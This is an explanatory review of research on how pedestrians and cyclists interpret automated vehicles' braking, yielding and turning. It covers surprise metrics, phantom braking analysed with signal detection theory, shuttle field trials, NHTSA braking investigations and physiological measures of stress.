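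The 65% is not strong evidence of a mistaken perception. Participants had to choose between "stopping" and "passing", and the car stopped in two thirds of the scenarios. Someone who noticed this but could not tell what the car was doing would do well to answer "stopping" every time. Nearly 90% is harder to explain this way, and guessing cannot account for the effect of speed. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, but Tian and colleagues did not analyse those ratings, so the 90% may include many people who were barely sure.

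τ̇ is −1 for any car at constant speed, fast or slow, so people who think a slow car at constant speed is stopping must be using speed itself as a cue. This is often sensible with human drivers, because those whom Merat and colleagues observed mostly gave way when they were already going slowly. A pedestrian who has learned to expect slow cars to give way will expect the same of an automated car, which may be going slowly because it is searching for an address or responding to uncertainty about a parked van.

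Speed also affects people's willingness to take a gap, in the opposite direction. If two cars are the same number of seconds away, pedestrians are more likely to cross in front of the faster one, which is further away and whose image grows more slowly. At 4.6 seconds away, a car doing 50 km/h is 64 metres from the pedestrian. A car doing 25 km/h is 32 metres away, and its image grows about twice as fast. Researchers have often called this preference a bias, because the time available for crossing is the same and the faster car would do more harm.

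Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, dispute that description. They built a computer model of a pedestrian who sees distance and speed imprecisely and dislikes seeing an approaching car grow quickly in view. The simulated pedestrian learned by trial and error when to cross. Like real people, it came to prefer the gap in front of the faster car, and when the car was yielding, it crossed sooner in front of a slower one. On this account, pedestrians may be deciding about as well as their imprecise vision allows.

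Wang and colleagues compared their model with the choices of 20 people, who each watched 14 approaches in a virtual-reality headset and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. With so few trials per person, the match shows that noisy vision could produce the pattern, but people may instead follow a simpler rule of thumb even when it serves them badly.

In the same data, a car slowing from 50 km/h stopped either 4 or 8 metres from the participant. People cross more readily when a car stops further back, and looming may be part of the reason. To stop further away, a car has to brake harder from the same point, so τ̇ rises sooner. When the car is 20 metres away, τ̇ is about −0.38 if it will stop 4 metres short, but already about −0.17 if it will stop 8 metres short. Pedestrians may also interpret the extra space as deliberate, since a driver who only wanted to avoid a collision would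 not need to leave it.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) found the same ordering in its human data and reproduced it in a newer model: pedestrians crossed earlier when the car began braking earlier and stopped further from the crosswalk. Some simulated pedestrians turned back or ran after stepping out, and they abandoned crossings more often in denser traffic. The simulation does not show how often real people do the same, but a pedestrian's prediction about a car can prove wrong after they have left the kerb.

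### Why slowing for a turn is ambiguous

On a straight road, a car that slows down as it nears a crossing usually has little reason to do so except to let someone cross. A car about to turn has to slow down anyway. The car in the earlier example, which brakes at 2 m/s² from 40 metres away, would reach the crossing at about 21 km/h, a plausible speed for taking a corner. Braking at 3 m/s² would stop it. A cyclist riding straight across the car's path sees it slow down in both cases, and must tell from a modest difference in braking whether it is yielding or about to turn in front of her.

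In her Dresden dissertation, *Interaction at Intersections*, Anna Marie Harkin calls this kinematic ambiguity, meaning that the motion has more than one reasonable interpretation. (Kevin Harkin, who ran the focus groups described earlier, is a different researcher.) She studied it in two video experiments and one field study, and based the movements in the videos on observations of human drivers turning.

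*What to rely on* (2023), an experiment with pedestrians, found that the turning car's motion and distance were still the main influences on whether people would cross and how safe they felt, even when the situation was ambiguous.

For *Implicit communication in cyclist-vehicle interaction* (2024), 42 people sat on a bicycle set-up in a laboratory and watched videos from the position of a cyclist riding straight through a junction. An oncoming car turned left across their path in one of four ways:

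| What the turning car did | How cyclists responded |
|---|---|
| Braked early and continuously to let the cyclist pass | Best on all three measures: least anticipation of risk, highest perceived safety, strongest intention to keep cycling |
| Braked later and harder to let the cyclist pass | Less favourable than early braking |
| Accelerated to clear the junction before the cyclist arrived | More anticipation of risk than with late braking, but no lower perceived safety or intention to keep cycling |
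| Drove on a course that would have ended in a collision | Worst |

Early braking has an advantage here too, even though a car that slows early might be preparing to turn. The reason may be that a car that brakes early and keeps braking is soon moving more slowly than any turn requires, and its motion is then no longer ambiguous.

The accelerating car took the cyclist's right of way, yet participants felt no less safe than with the car that braked late and hard. This may be partly because the accelerating car was easy to interpret. A cyclist can see that it will go first and soon be out of the way, but when a car approaches fast and brakes late, she is unsure for longer whether it will yield. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

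Whether the video presented the car as automated made little difference overall. But when the car braked early and continuously, which was otherwise the most reassuring condition, participants were less certain whether they would keep cycling if they believed the car was automated. Perhaps people trust a human driver who slows down gently to give way, but are less sure that software will.

Harkin's field study, *Predictors of cyclists' and pedestrians' behavior in interactions with turning (Automated) vehicles* (2025), took place at a junction with traffic lights in Munich. A hidden driver turned a car across the path of pedestrians and cyclists who did not know they were in an experiment. Cameras recorded their behavior, and researchers surveyed people after they had crossed. The researchers controlled for age, gender and the car's motion to test whether the apparent absence of a driver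 had its own effect.

According to Lee and Domeyer's summary, people started crossing sooner in front of the seemingly automated car than in front of the ordinary one, and turned their heads towards it more often during and after the crossing. They did not report feeling less safe. The car's motion had a particularly strong influence on behaviour and also seemed to affect how safe people felt.

The head turns are difficult to interpret. Harkin describes them as heightened vigilance, but younger people and men looked back most often, which Lee and Domeyer suggest may reflect an interest in the technology or a different perception of risk. Someone who has already crossed and turns to look at an empty driver's seat is not necessarily worried. Few road users recognised the car as automated, so either those few produced most of the difference, or people reacted to something odd about the car without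 concluding that it was driving itself.

### Putting a number on surprise

Someone who predicts that a car will stop is surprised when it speeds up instead. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), who all worked at Waymo, set out to measure that kind of surprise in traffic. They start from Itti and Baldi's principle that surprise requires uncertainty and an observer. An event is surprising relative to what someone believed beforehand. If those beliefs take the form of probabilities, there are two established ways to calculate how surprising the event was.

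Surprisal measures how improbable the event was. If the observer gave event x the probability P(x), its surprisal is

−log P(x)

Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. An event that was certain to happen has a surprisal of zero, one with a probability of 1 in 2 has 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has 4.6.

Bayesian surprise measures how much the event changes the observer's beliefs. It compares the probability of each hypothesis M before the event, P(M), with the probability afterwards, P(M|x), using a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

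Σ P(M|x) log [P(M|x) / P(M)]

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. If the event leaves every probability as it was, the result is zero.

For example, a pedestrian at a crossing might see a robotaxi approaching and give a 0.9 probability that it will yield (the probabilities here are invented). Then the car accelerates. She thinks a car that is going to yield would accelerate with a probability of only 0.05, perhaps to close a long gap before braking, while a car that isn't would do so with a probability of 0.7.

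The total probability she gave to acceleration was 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.115. Its surprisal is −log 0.115, or about 2.2 nats. By Bayes' rule, her belief that the car will yield becomes 0.045/0.115, or about 0.39. The Bayesian surprise is

0.39 log(0.39/0.9) + 0.61 log(0.61/0.1) ≈ 0.77 nats

A moment earlier she was confident that the car would stop, and now she thinks it more likely that it won't.

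The two measures can differ. A bright pink robotaxi might have high surprisal because it is improbable, but its colour would not change anyone's belief about whether it would stop, so the Bayesian surprise about yielding would be zero.

Bayes' rule also shows why it is hard to tell from braking whether a turning car is yielding. Evidence changes a belief only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another, and a turning car usually slows down whether or not it is yielding. Suppose a cyclist thinks a car is equally likely to yield or not, and then it slows down. On a straight road, she might expect a yielding car to slow with probability 0.95 and any other car with probability 0.1, so her belief that it is yielding rises from 0.5 to 0.90. If the car is turning, she might expect it to slow with probability 0.9 even if it isn't yielding, so the same braking raises her belief only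 to 0.51.

### The same car, different observers

Since surprise depends on prior belief, several people watching one car can be surprised to very different degrees. Suppose four pedestrians see the robotaxi accelerate. They agree about how yielding and non-yielding cars behave, but differ in how strongly they expected this one to yield:

| Belief that the car will yield, before | After | Surprisal (nats) | Bayesian surprise (nats) |
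|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.88 | 2.87 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.39 | 2.16 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

People's expectations from the news, advertising or earlier encounters affect what they experience at the kerb. For example, a pedestrian who expects little of an automated car is hardly surprised when it speeds up.

The pedestrian most confident that the car will yield has the highest surprisal of the four when it accelerates, but her Bayesian surprise is low because she barely changes her mind. She still puts the probability that it will yield at 0.88, and she may step out, assuming that it is about to brake.

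*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) makes a related criticism of Bayesian surprise. As an observer accumulates data, each new observation shifts her beliefs less, and she becomes "stubborn". Her Bayesian surprise can then be small even for rare events that matter. A commuter who has crossed in front of robotaxis 500 times without trouble might treat one failure to stop as a fluke, and her Bayesian surprise would be small. She would be wrong if the failure followed a change in the software.

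### Waymo's own measures

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues found surprisal awkward to use on real traffic, partly because it is seldom zero, even when the most likely thing happens. If a car could make any of five equally likely movements, each has a surprisal of 1.6 nats, although no one would be surprised by any of them. In earlier laboratory research by Macedo and colleagues, people reported no surprise when the most expected outcome occurred.

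Another problem is that a car's future position is continuous, so to calculate surprisal, a researcher has to divide the road into bins and estimate the probability that the car would end up in a particular one. Halving the width of the bins roughly halves that probability and adds about 0.7 nats to the surprisal, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of bin width.

Their first measure, residual information, solves both problems by comparing the event with the most probable alternative:

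log [P(most likely outcome) / P(x)]

Residual information is zero when the most likely outcome occurs, and the bin width cancels out. For the pedestrian who gave a probability of 0.115 to acceleration and 0.885 to anything else, the car's acceleration has a residual information of log(0.885/0.115), or about 2.0 nats. If the car had not accelerated, the residual information would have been zero, but the surprisal would still have been 0.12 nats.

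Antithesis, their other measure, is a modified form of Bayesian surprise. Ordinary Bayesian surprise rises even when new information confirms an expectation or settles which of several plausible things is happening. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway with its indicator on. The driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch the indicator off, and neither would surprise anyone. But learning which is true changes an observer's probabilities, and so produces Bayesian surprise.

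Antithesis leaves this out by counting only outcomes that meet two conditions. The observer must have thought the outcome less likely than was typical for her predictions, and the new information must have made it more likely. For the pedestrian, "it will not yield" meets both conditions because its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.61, and antithesis is 0.61 log(0.61/0.1), or about 1.1 nats. If the car had not accelerated, her belief that it would yield would have risen from 0.9 to 0.97. Bayesian surprise would then have been 0.03 nats, and antithesis would have been zero because nothing she thought unlikely had become more likely.

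A measure based on changing predictions can also detect a surprise sooner. When a car begins to brake hard, its position is at first close to what was expected, but the prediction of where it will be in a second or two changes a lot.

To try the measures on real traffic, the team used a machine-learning model's predictions to represent an observer's beliefs. Waymo had trained the model on recorded traffic to predict where road users would go. For each moment, it gives a spread of probable positions, which widens the further ahead it predicts. The researchers compared the model's predictions from one or two seconds earlier with what happened, or with its current predictions.

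The researchers chose two events that Waymo's sensors had recorded between other vehicles. In one, a car cut suddenly in front of a neighbouring vehicle. In the other, a car braked and stopped abruptly during a right turn with another vehicle behind it. Surprise peaked about when the researchers expected, and antithesis was zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise was. The size and timing of the peaks depended on settings such as how far back the earlier prediction went, but the researchers found no clear pattern when they varied how far ahead the model predicted.

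The two events were selected because they looked surprising, so they can show that the calculation works but not how reliably it detects surprise. Both also involved only vehicles. A more basic limitation for pedestrians is that surprise was calculated from the predictions of Waymo's model, which was trained on far more traffic than any person has seen and uses a robotaxi's sensors. A manoeuvre that the model scores as routine may surprise a tourist. If robotaxis became a large part of the traffic in its training data, their habits would also score as less surprising, whether or not people had got used to them.

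*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) estimates how disruptive a surprise would be. A model predicts how everyone in a scene will move, then repeats the prediction assuming that one vehicle suddenly brakes. The more the others' predicted paths change, the higher the scene's surprise potential. A robotaxi braking on an empty street would score low, and one braking with a cyclist just behind it would score high, whether or not there was a real hazard. The measure covers only how people would have to move, not what they would think.

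### Surprise is not fear

These formulas use only probabilities and leave out what is at stake, so an unexpected acceleration scores the same 2.2 nats at 3 metres as at 30. A pleasant surprise can also score as highly as an unpleasant one. For example, a pedestrian might be 90% sure that a car will drive past, and think that a passing car has a 0.05 chance of braking and a yielding car 0.7. If the car brakes, her surprise is again 2.2 nats, though she would probably be relieved.

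People can also be afraid without being surprised. Someone waiting on a narrow kerb may be frightened of a lorry that passes close to her at the speed and distance she predicted. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues similarly distinguish closeness from surprise, and suggest counting an encounter as a traffic conflict only if it involves both. A cyclist who deliberately cuts close behind a moving car is near it but not surprised, so that encounter would not count. The researchers expect predictable driving to support trust, but they did not ask road users how they felt.

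Researchers have to measure fear separately. *Perceived safety and predictability of human/AV interactions* (Figalova, He and colleagues, 2023) defines predictability as a property that lets people determine what a system will do. It also describes a driving-simulator experiment in which people supervised an automated car through 18 merging events and pressed a sensor to show how much risk they felt at each moment. The peaks in the sensor readings closely matched the ratings participants gave aloud afterwards. Pupil size followed perceived risk only in the most critical events. Heart rate rose during the events, but no further in the more critical ones. The participants were inside the car and could brake, unlike a pedestrian in front of it.

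## Sudden braking with no visible cause

Phantom braking is sudden braking by an automated system when there is no real hazard. For example, a car may stop for a plastic bag blowing across the road because its software treats the bag as something to avoid. Even when a stop is justified, people nearby may see no reason for it, since a parked van can block their view of a pedestrian the car's sensors have detected. A cyclist close behind has to avoid hitting the car in either case, but what she thinks caused the stop may affect how she responds to the next one.

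### Why software brakes for nothing

*Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem using signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and machines decide whether something is there when the evidence is unreliable. As a car nears a crossing, its software brakes if the sensors' evidence of a pedestrian exceeds a threshold. Because an empty crossing sometimes produces strong evidence and an occupied one sometimes produces weak evidence, lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer pedestrians but stop unnecessarily more often.

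How well the system can tell an occupied crossing from an empty one is a separate matter, which the theory measures as

d′ = Z(correct brake rate) − Z(phantom brake rate)

The correct brake rate is the share of occupied crossings at which the car stops, and the phantom brake rate is the share of empty crossings at which it stops. Z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.75) is 0.674 and Z(0.99) is 2.326. If the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread at occupied and empty crossings, d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the car is as likely to stop at an empty crossing as at an occupied one.

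Berge and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical rates. One car stops at 99% of occupied crossings and 75% of empty ones:

d′ = 2.326 − 0.674 ≈ 1.65

Another stops at only 25% of occupied crossings and 1% of empty ones:

d′ = −0.674 − (−2.326) ≈ 1.65

The two cars have equally good sensors and differ only in their thresholds, but a bystander would think one jumpy and the other reckless. The paper calls the jumpy car "conservative" and the reckless one "liberal". These words usually have the opposite meanings in signal detection theory, where a liberal observer readily reports a signal.

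Most crossings are empty, which makes false stops more common than the rates alone might suggest. Suppose that 5 of every 100 crossings hold a pedestrian. The table applies that figure, which is also hypothetical, to both cars and to a third with the same d′ and a threshold halfway between theirs:

| Threshold | Stops when occupied | Stops when empty | Total stops per 100 crossings | Stops with a pedestrian there | Pedestrians missed |
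|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 75% | 76 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 23 | 4 | 1 |
| High | 25% | 1% | 2.2 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The car with the low threshold stops for nearly every pedestrian, but only about 5 of its 76 stops have a visible cause. A car with better sensors that stopped at 99% of occupied crossings and 1% of empty ones, a d′ of 4.65, would make about 6 stops, one of them at an empty crossing.

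Choosing between the low and high thresholds means deciding how many false stops are worth accepting to avoid missing one pedestrian. In the example, the low threshold misses 3.7 fewer pedestrians per 100 crossings and causes about 70 more false stops. It is therefore better if missing a pedestrian is more than 19 times as bad as a false stop, and most people would probably put the ratio far higher. Berge and colleagues think manufacturers prefer to err towards braking for safety and liability reasons.

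A false stop does more harm when a cyclist is close behind than on an empty street, so the best threshold for braking depends partly on who is following. The theory also simplifies braking to a single yes-or-no decision. A real car can slow gently while its sensors gather more evidence and brake hard only if the evidence holds up, so its threshold for slowing down can be lower than its threshold for an emergency stop.

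### What a following cyclist can infer from the brakes

To describe the cyclist's side, Berge and colleagues adapt Wickens and colleagues' model of people working alongside automated alarms. The software and the cyclist each assess the same street and decide whether to brake. The cyclist can also see the software's decision from the car's brake lights and slowing. How much weight she gives the car's behaviour, relative to her own view of the road, depends on how much she trusts the car.

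A cyclist could use Bayes' rule to estimate how much she can infer from the car's behaviour. In the hypothetical example, a cyclist who cannot yet see the crossing should put the chance of a pedestrian at 5%. If the car ahead has the low threshold, the chance rises only to 6.5% when it brakes, but falls to 0.2% when it keeps going. If the car has the high threshold, the chance rises to 57% when it brakes, but falls only to 3.8% when it keeps going. So she can infer very little when a low-threshold car brakes or a high-threshold car keeps going. However, she cannot see the car's threshold and has to guess it from what the car has done before.

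One predicted reaction is for cyclists to copy the car, braking when it brakes and continuing when it continues. This is risky if the car fails to detect pedestrians, because the cyclist will fail to notice them too. A cyclist who relies on the car to detect hazards may also pay less attention to the road, so a sudden stop is more likely to surprise her. Berge and colleagues warn that she could hit the back of the car, or swerve, lose her balance and fall. Even if she brakes in time, braking too abruptly could throw her over the handlebars.

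The cyclist's other option is to ignore the brake lights, which becomes tempting after the car has stopped at many empty crossings. She then relies on her own view of the road and may overtake rather than slow down. Behind a car that often brakes for no reason, she would usually be right that nobody was there. But when the car has stopped for a pedestrian, it may hide that person until the cyclist is alongside, and she would reach them at speed. Even if nobody is crossing, she has to get round a car that is stopping in front of her, possibly by moving into other traffic.

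### The Delft cycling demonstration

Berge and colleagues demonstrated the idea in a virtual-reality cycling simulator at Delft University of Technology. The only participant, S.B., was a co-author of the paper. She sat on a real bicycle mounted on a trainer and wore a headset. She could pedal and brake but not steer, and she followed an automated car along a straight road with zebra crossings.

She rode four times, passing 16 crossings on each ride. A pedestrian stood still about 1.5 metres from the roadside at eight of them, and the other eight were empty. The car braked in a different pattern on each ride, with the order of the events shuffled:

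| Car | Stopped for a pedestrian | Stopped at an empty crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Conservative | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Liberal | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Perfect | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Over the four rides, the car stopped 28 times, including 8 when there was nobody to stop for. The cyclist braked to a stop all 28 times, starting to slow between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds after the car did. At the 12 crossings where the car failed to stop for a pedestrian, she also rode on, at almost constant speed. She mostly looked straight ahead towards the car, and tended to look at the pedestrian only once she had slowed down or stopped.

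The car and bicycle were generally travelling at nearly 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, so the bicycle covered 8 to 13 metres during the reaction time before it began to slow. A cyclist who then brakes as hard as the car needs at least that much clear road between her front wheel and the car's bumper. The simulator kept the car 14 to 21 metres ahead, measured from centre to centre, until it neared a crossing. A cyclist 5 metres behind at the same speed would hit the car. An ordinary cyclist might also react more slowly than an author who knew that the car would sometimes stop for no reason.

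Berge and colleagues suggest that the cyclist had become complacent and relied on the car to notice pedestrians for her. Their other explanations are that she may have understood the task in her own way, that cyclists may be inclined to disregard traffic rules, and that the pedestrians never moved whether or not she stopped.

Her braking is weak evidence that she was copying the car. She couldn't steer, so she had to brake whenever the car stopped or else run into it. Only her behavior toward the 12 pedestrians she passed could show that she was following the car's example, but she never rode without a car, so we don't know whether she would have stopped for them on her own. She may have braked only for things in her way, and the motionless pedestrians were at the roadside. The demonstration shows that researchers can stage phantom braking safely in a simulator, and it gives one informed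 person's reaction times. It cannot show how often cyclists copy an automated car or how many learn to ignore one.

No larger experiment on cyclists and phantom braking appears to have followed since 2024. A useful one would need riders who did not know the study's design, could overtake, and sometimes met pedestrians who stepped into the road. It would also need some rides that show how the same people treat pedestrians without a car ahead to copy.

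In *Triangulating the future*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight traffic-safety researchers in the Netherlands and Norway, then had them rate 20 situations involving a cyclist and a vehicle. The experts expected only two of these situations to become more common with automated vehicles. Phantom braking had the larger expected increase, 0.63 points on a five-point scale. The other situation was a cycle lane that ends at a junction and forces the cyclist to merge with traffic.

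The experts rated the likelihood of an accident from phantom braking at 2.88 out of 5, compared with 4.38 for a vehicle turning right across a cyclist's path. One said that a cyclist hitting a vehicle from behind is already "not an unusual accident", and thought sudden stops might make it more frequent. These are the informed guesses of eight people, who had themselves brought up phantom braking in the interviews.

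### False stops by automated shuttles

Automated shuttles, small electric buses that follow fixed routes at low speed, provide field evidence of needless braking around cyclists. For *Interact or counteract?* (2022), De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues filmed two of them on a 1.2-kilometre route in Oslo between May and November 2019. The shuttles drove at up to 18 km/h, with a steward on board who could take over. Their software monitored a safety zone around the vehicle. If someone entered the zone, the shuttle could only slow down or stop, because it could not leave its programmed path.

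Most cyclists were faster than the shuttles and overtook them. On three of the shared stretches of road, only 5% to 21% of the cyclists who caught up with a shuttle stayed behind it. De Ceunynck and colleagues report that overtaking often made the shuttles brake or stop unnecessarily, but they do not say how often. They also describe a study by Pelikan in the Swedish city of Linköping, where shuttles often braked suddenly when a cyclist or car pulled in ahead, and this continued throughout the trial. The overtaking cyclist is already in front by then and may never notice, but a second cyclist following the shuttle has to react to the stop.

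Shuttles sometimes braked when no other road user was involved. Berge and colleagues cite a trial in the Dutch village of Appelscha, where someone had to cut the tall grass beside the route because it was triggering the shuttle's emergency brake. *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?* (Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau, 2021) summarises video from several Norwegian trials, in which one shuttle reacted to a bird and others stopped for no obvious reason. After a hard stop, a shuttle often had trouble starting again and the operator had to drive. The researchers recorded no accidents. In the town of Ski, operators took over whenever they saw a pedestrian ahead, to prevent needless stops, so the recordings there will have missed some of the false stops the software would have made.

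The Oslo trials also come close to a real example of the trade-off between misses and false stops. At one junction in 2019, shuttles turning right failed to yield to 23 of 61 cyclists who were riding straight on. *Video observation of encounters between the automated shuttles and other traffic participants* (Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau, 2021) covers 220 hours of video from the same junction the following year, and reports 83 encounters with other road users and frequent hard stops.

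According to De Ceunynck and colleagues, the shuttles now appeared to yield to cyclists more often, but frequently by stopping hard, and none of the hard stops was needed to prevent a crash. A lower threshold would have this effect, but the team could not tell whether the change came from new settings for that junction or from better software in general. In several cases the shuttle and the cyclist each stopped to let the other go, which may mean that cyclists did not trust the shuttle to yield.

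The shuttles braked unnecessarily but still did not reliably yield to pedestrians at crossings. In 2019 they failed to yield in 20 of 78 encounters (26%) at one site and 16 of 32 (50%) at another. Human drivers at the same sites did no better, failing in 31% and 50% of encounters. A single threshold cannot easily explain why a shuttle would stop for a passing cyclist but not for someone on a zebra crossing. The shuttle brakes for anything that enters its safety zone, but yielding at a crossing probably also requires the software to predict that a person some distance away is about to walk. Pedestrians who have seen a shuttle stop for no visible reason therefore cannot safely assume that it will yield to them.

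These vehicles were slower and cruder than today's robotaxis, so the shuttle trials cannot show how often a robotaxi makes a false stop.

### Investigations of unexpected braking by cars

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in May 2024 into Zoox, a robotaxi developer owned by Amazon. Two Toyota Highlanders with Zoox's driving system had braked suddenly in daylight, and a motorcyclist ran into the back of each one and suffered minor injuries. Shepardson (2024), in *U.S. Agency Seeks More Details on Self-Driving Zoox Crashes*, reported that the agency was particularly concerned about people behind the cars who were "unable to reasonably anticipate or react to the unexpected sudden braking".

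In both crashes, the cars braked in response to another road user, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1*. Zoox's account of one incident describes a vehicle that came round other traffic, closed quickly on the back of the Zoox car and moved across from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and "braked unnecessarily hard". Braking when a vehicle is catching up from behind makes a collision with it more likely.

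Zoox recalled the software in March 2025. The recall notice (NHTSA, 2025) covers 258 vehicles and lists two situations in which the car might brake hard unexpectedly: a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind, and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. The crosswalk fault occurred when the car's traffic light had just turned green (Claims Journal, 2025), so anyone behind would have expected the car to set off. Zoox had already updated all the affected driverless cars by 7 November 2024. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) listed four crashes when the agency closed its investigation at the end of March.

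Signal detection theory still applies to these cases if the signal is defined as an approaching collision rather than the presence of a person. The software had detected a real road user but misjudged what would happen next. Better sensors alone might not prevent such a stop, because it depends on how well the software predicts people's movements.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a much larger investigation, found less danger. It covers 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 and about 25,900 reports about their driver-assistance systems, excluding duplicates. Drivers typically described slowing by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in their lane. Many said it happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road.

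Some of the sudden braking in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Losing the radar could have reduced d′, but Tesla may also have changed the threshold, and the published findings do not separate the two effects. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the braking. Reports to the agency later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. These counts are a rough guide to how often the cars braked, because complaints also rose when the problem was in the news.

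NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed. The braking had not shortened the gap to the vehicles behind enough to cause a crash, and drivers usually cancelled it by pressing the accelerator. This offers little reassurance to a cyclist behind a driverless car in a city, because she may be only a few metres from its bumper and nobody on board can press the accelerator.

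## Stress, fear and loss of control

Suppose a robotaxi stops a few metres short of a crosswalk and then creeps forward. A pedestrian at the kerb can't tell whether it is yielding. She may be mildly annoyed, or her heart may start to pound. Her reaction depends on what she thinks the car could do to her and whether she thinks she can do anything about it.

### From not knowing to feeling stressed

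Franssen, Verstegen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological uncertainty in human experience and behavior*, reviewed 27 articles on what uncertainty feels like and does to people. They define it as the mental experience of lacking the knowledge to predict an outcome or to tell which of several possibilities is true. Uncertainty in this sense is a state of the observer, so an unpredictable vehicle may not cause it. For example, a pedestrian who is 99% sure that a robotaxi will yield feels hardly any uncertainty, even if the robotaxi drives erratically and that confidence is mistaken.

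The effect of uncertainty on people depends on their appraisal, or judgement of what the situation means for them. According to the review, uncertainty has harmful effects when people appraise it as a threat or a lack of control. Eleven of the 27 articles reported such effects, including discomfort, nervousness and worse decisions. Ten reported benefits, such as curiosity and longer-lasting pleasure, and some reported both. Someone watching a hesitant robotaxi from a café may simply be curious, but a person standing in front of it may feel threatened because they could get hurt.

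Perceived control is the belief that one's own actions can change the outcome. A pedestrian on the kerb has plenty of control because she can step back. She has less halfway across the road, and even less if she thinks nothing she does will influence the car. With a human driver, she could at least wave or shout. The people who edged towards the road in Tran and Parker's headset experiments may have been trying to regain some control as well as to test the car.

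If a pedestrian or cyclist feels threatened, the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, becomes more active. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* describes how blood pressure, heart rate and sweating then increase, while a separate hormonal pathway releases cortisol. These steps may not happen in order, because a car that lurches forward can make someone jump before they have judged whether it is a threat.

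The best evidence that uncertainty itself causes stress comes from an experiment with electric shocks by de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*. Participants learned how likely various images were to precede a shock, and the probabilities changed over time. Reported stress, pupil size and skin conductance all followed "irreducible" uncertainty, which remains even when a person knows the odds. With two possible outcomes, it is greatest when both are equally likely. If p is the probability of one of them, a simple measure is

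p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and falls to zero as either outcome becomes certain.

The same manoeuvre can make some people more uncertain and others less, as the formula shows for the invented pedestrians from the discussion of surprise. One pedestrian gave a 0.9 probability that the robotaxi would yield, so her uncertainty was 0.09. When it accelerated, her estimate fell to 0.39 and her uncertainty rose to 0.24, close to the maximum. Another pedestrian's estimate fell from 0.5 to 0.07, so his uncertainty fell from 0.25 to 0.06. He is now almost sure that the car won't yield, which may frighten him more than not knowing did. The formula leaves out how bad each outcome would be and the fact that pedestrians, unlike participants in the electric-shock experiments, can usually wait.

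None of the 27 articles that Franssen and colleagues reviewed concerns automated vehicles. The evidence on negative emotion comes from classrooms, offices, laboratories and surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence on decisions includes an experiment in which people did not know whether they would have to give a speech, and a simulated hostage negotiation in which uncertainty made it harder to make a choice and carry it out. The review mentions a traffic study in which greater uncertainty slowed drivers' reactions when changing lanes, but only in its introduction. It is reasonable to guess that uncertainty about an automated vehicle slows a pedestrian's or cyclist's reactions, but this evidence does not test that.

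The review is also inconsistent about how the body reacts to uncertainty. It describes an experiment as showing that an unknown threat makes the heart and blood vessels react, but later reports that the same experiment found no significant relationship between uncertainty and that reaction.

Franssen and colleagues argue that people should feel as uncertain as the facts warrant, since discomfort can keep them out of a dangerous situation. Trying to remove all uncertainty would therefore not be sensible. A pedestrian who hesitates because a robotaxi really might move off is responding well, even if the uncertainty is unpleasant.

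### What skin conductance and heart rate measure

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so two electrodes on the palm can detect small changes in sweating. Researchers separate the slowly changing baseline from the brief rises on top of it, called skin conductance responses. The sympathetic nervous system controls the sweat glands, so skin conductance is a fairly direct measure of that system's activity.

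Heart rate is harder to interpret. The sympathetic system speeds the heart up, but the parasympathetic system, which is more active at rest, slows it down. A faster pulse can mean more of the former or less of the latter, and walking raises it anyway. Researchers therefore also examine how much the time between heartbeats varies. *A Multimodal Human-Centered Framework for Assessing Pedestrian Well-Being in the Wild* (2025) uses the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD) as a marker of parasympathetic activity:

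RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between successive intervals)

If four successive intervals between heartbeats last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 50, and the RMSSD is about 54 milliseconds. A lower value suggests that the parasympathetic system is slowing the heart less.

Neither measure detects fear specifically. Psychologists distinguish arousal, how activated a person is, from valence, how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* notes that skin conductance mainly reflects arousal, and that a large meta-analysis did not confirm that emotions such as fear and sadness each have their own bodily pattern. *Physiological Signatures of Emotional Processing*, a pilot experiment, found no significant difference in average skin conductance between images chosen to evoke fear, happiness,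 disgust, sadness or no emotion. A rise in a pedestrian's skin conductance in front of an empty robotaxi could therefore reflect either fear or delight.

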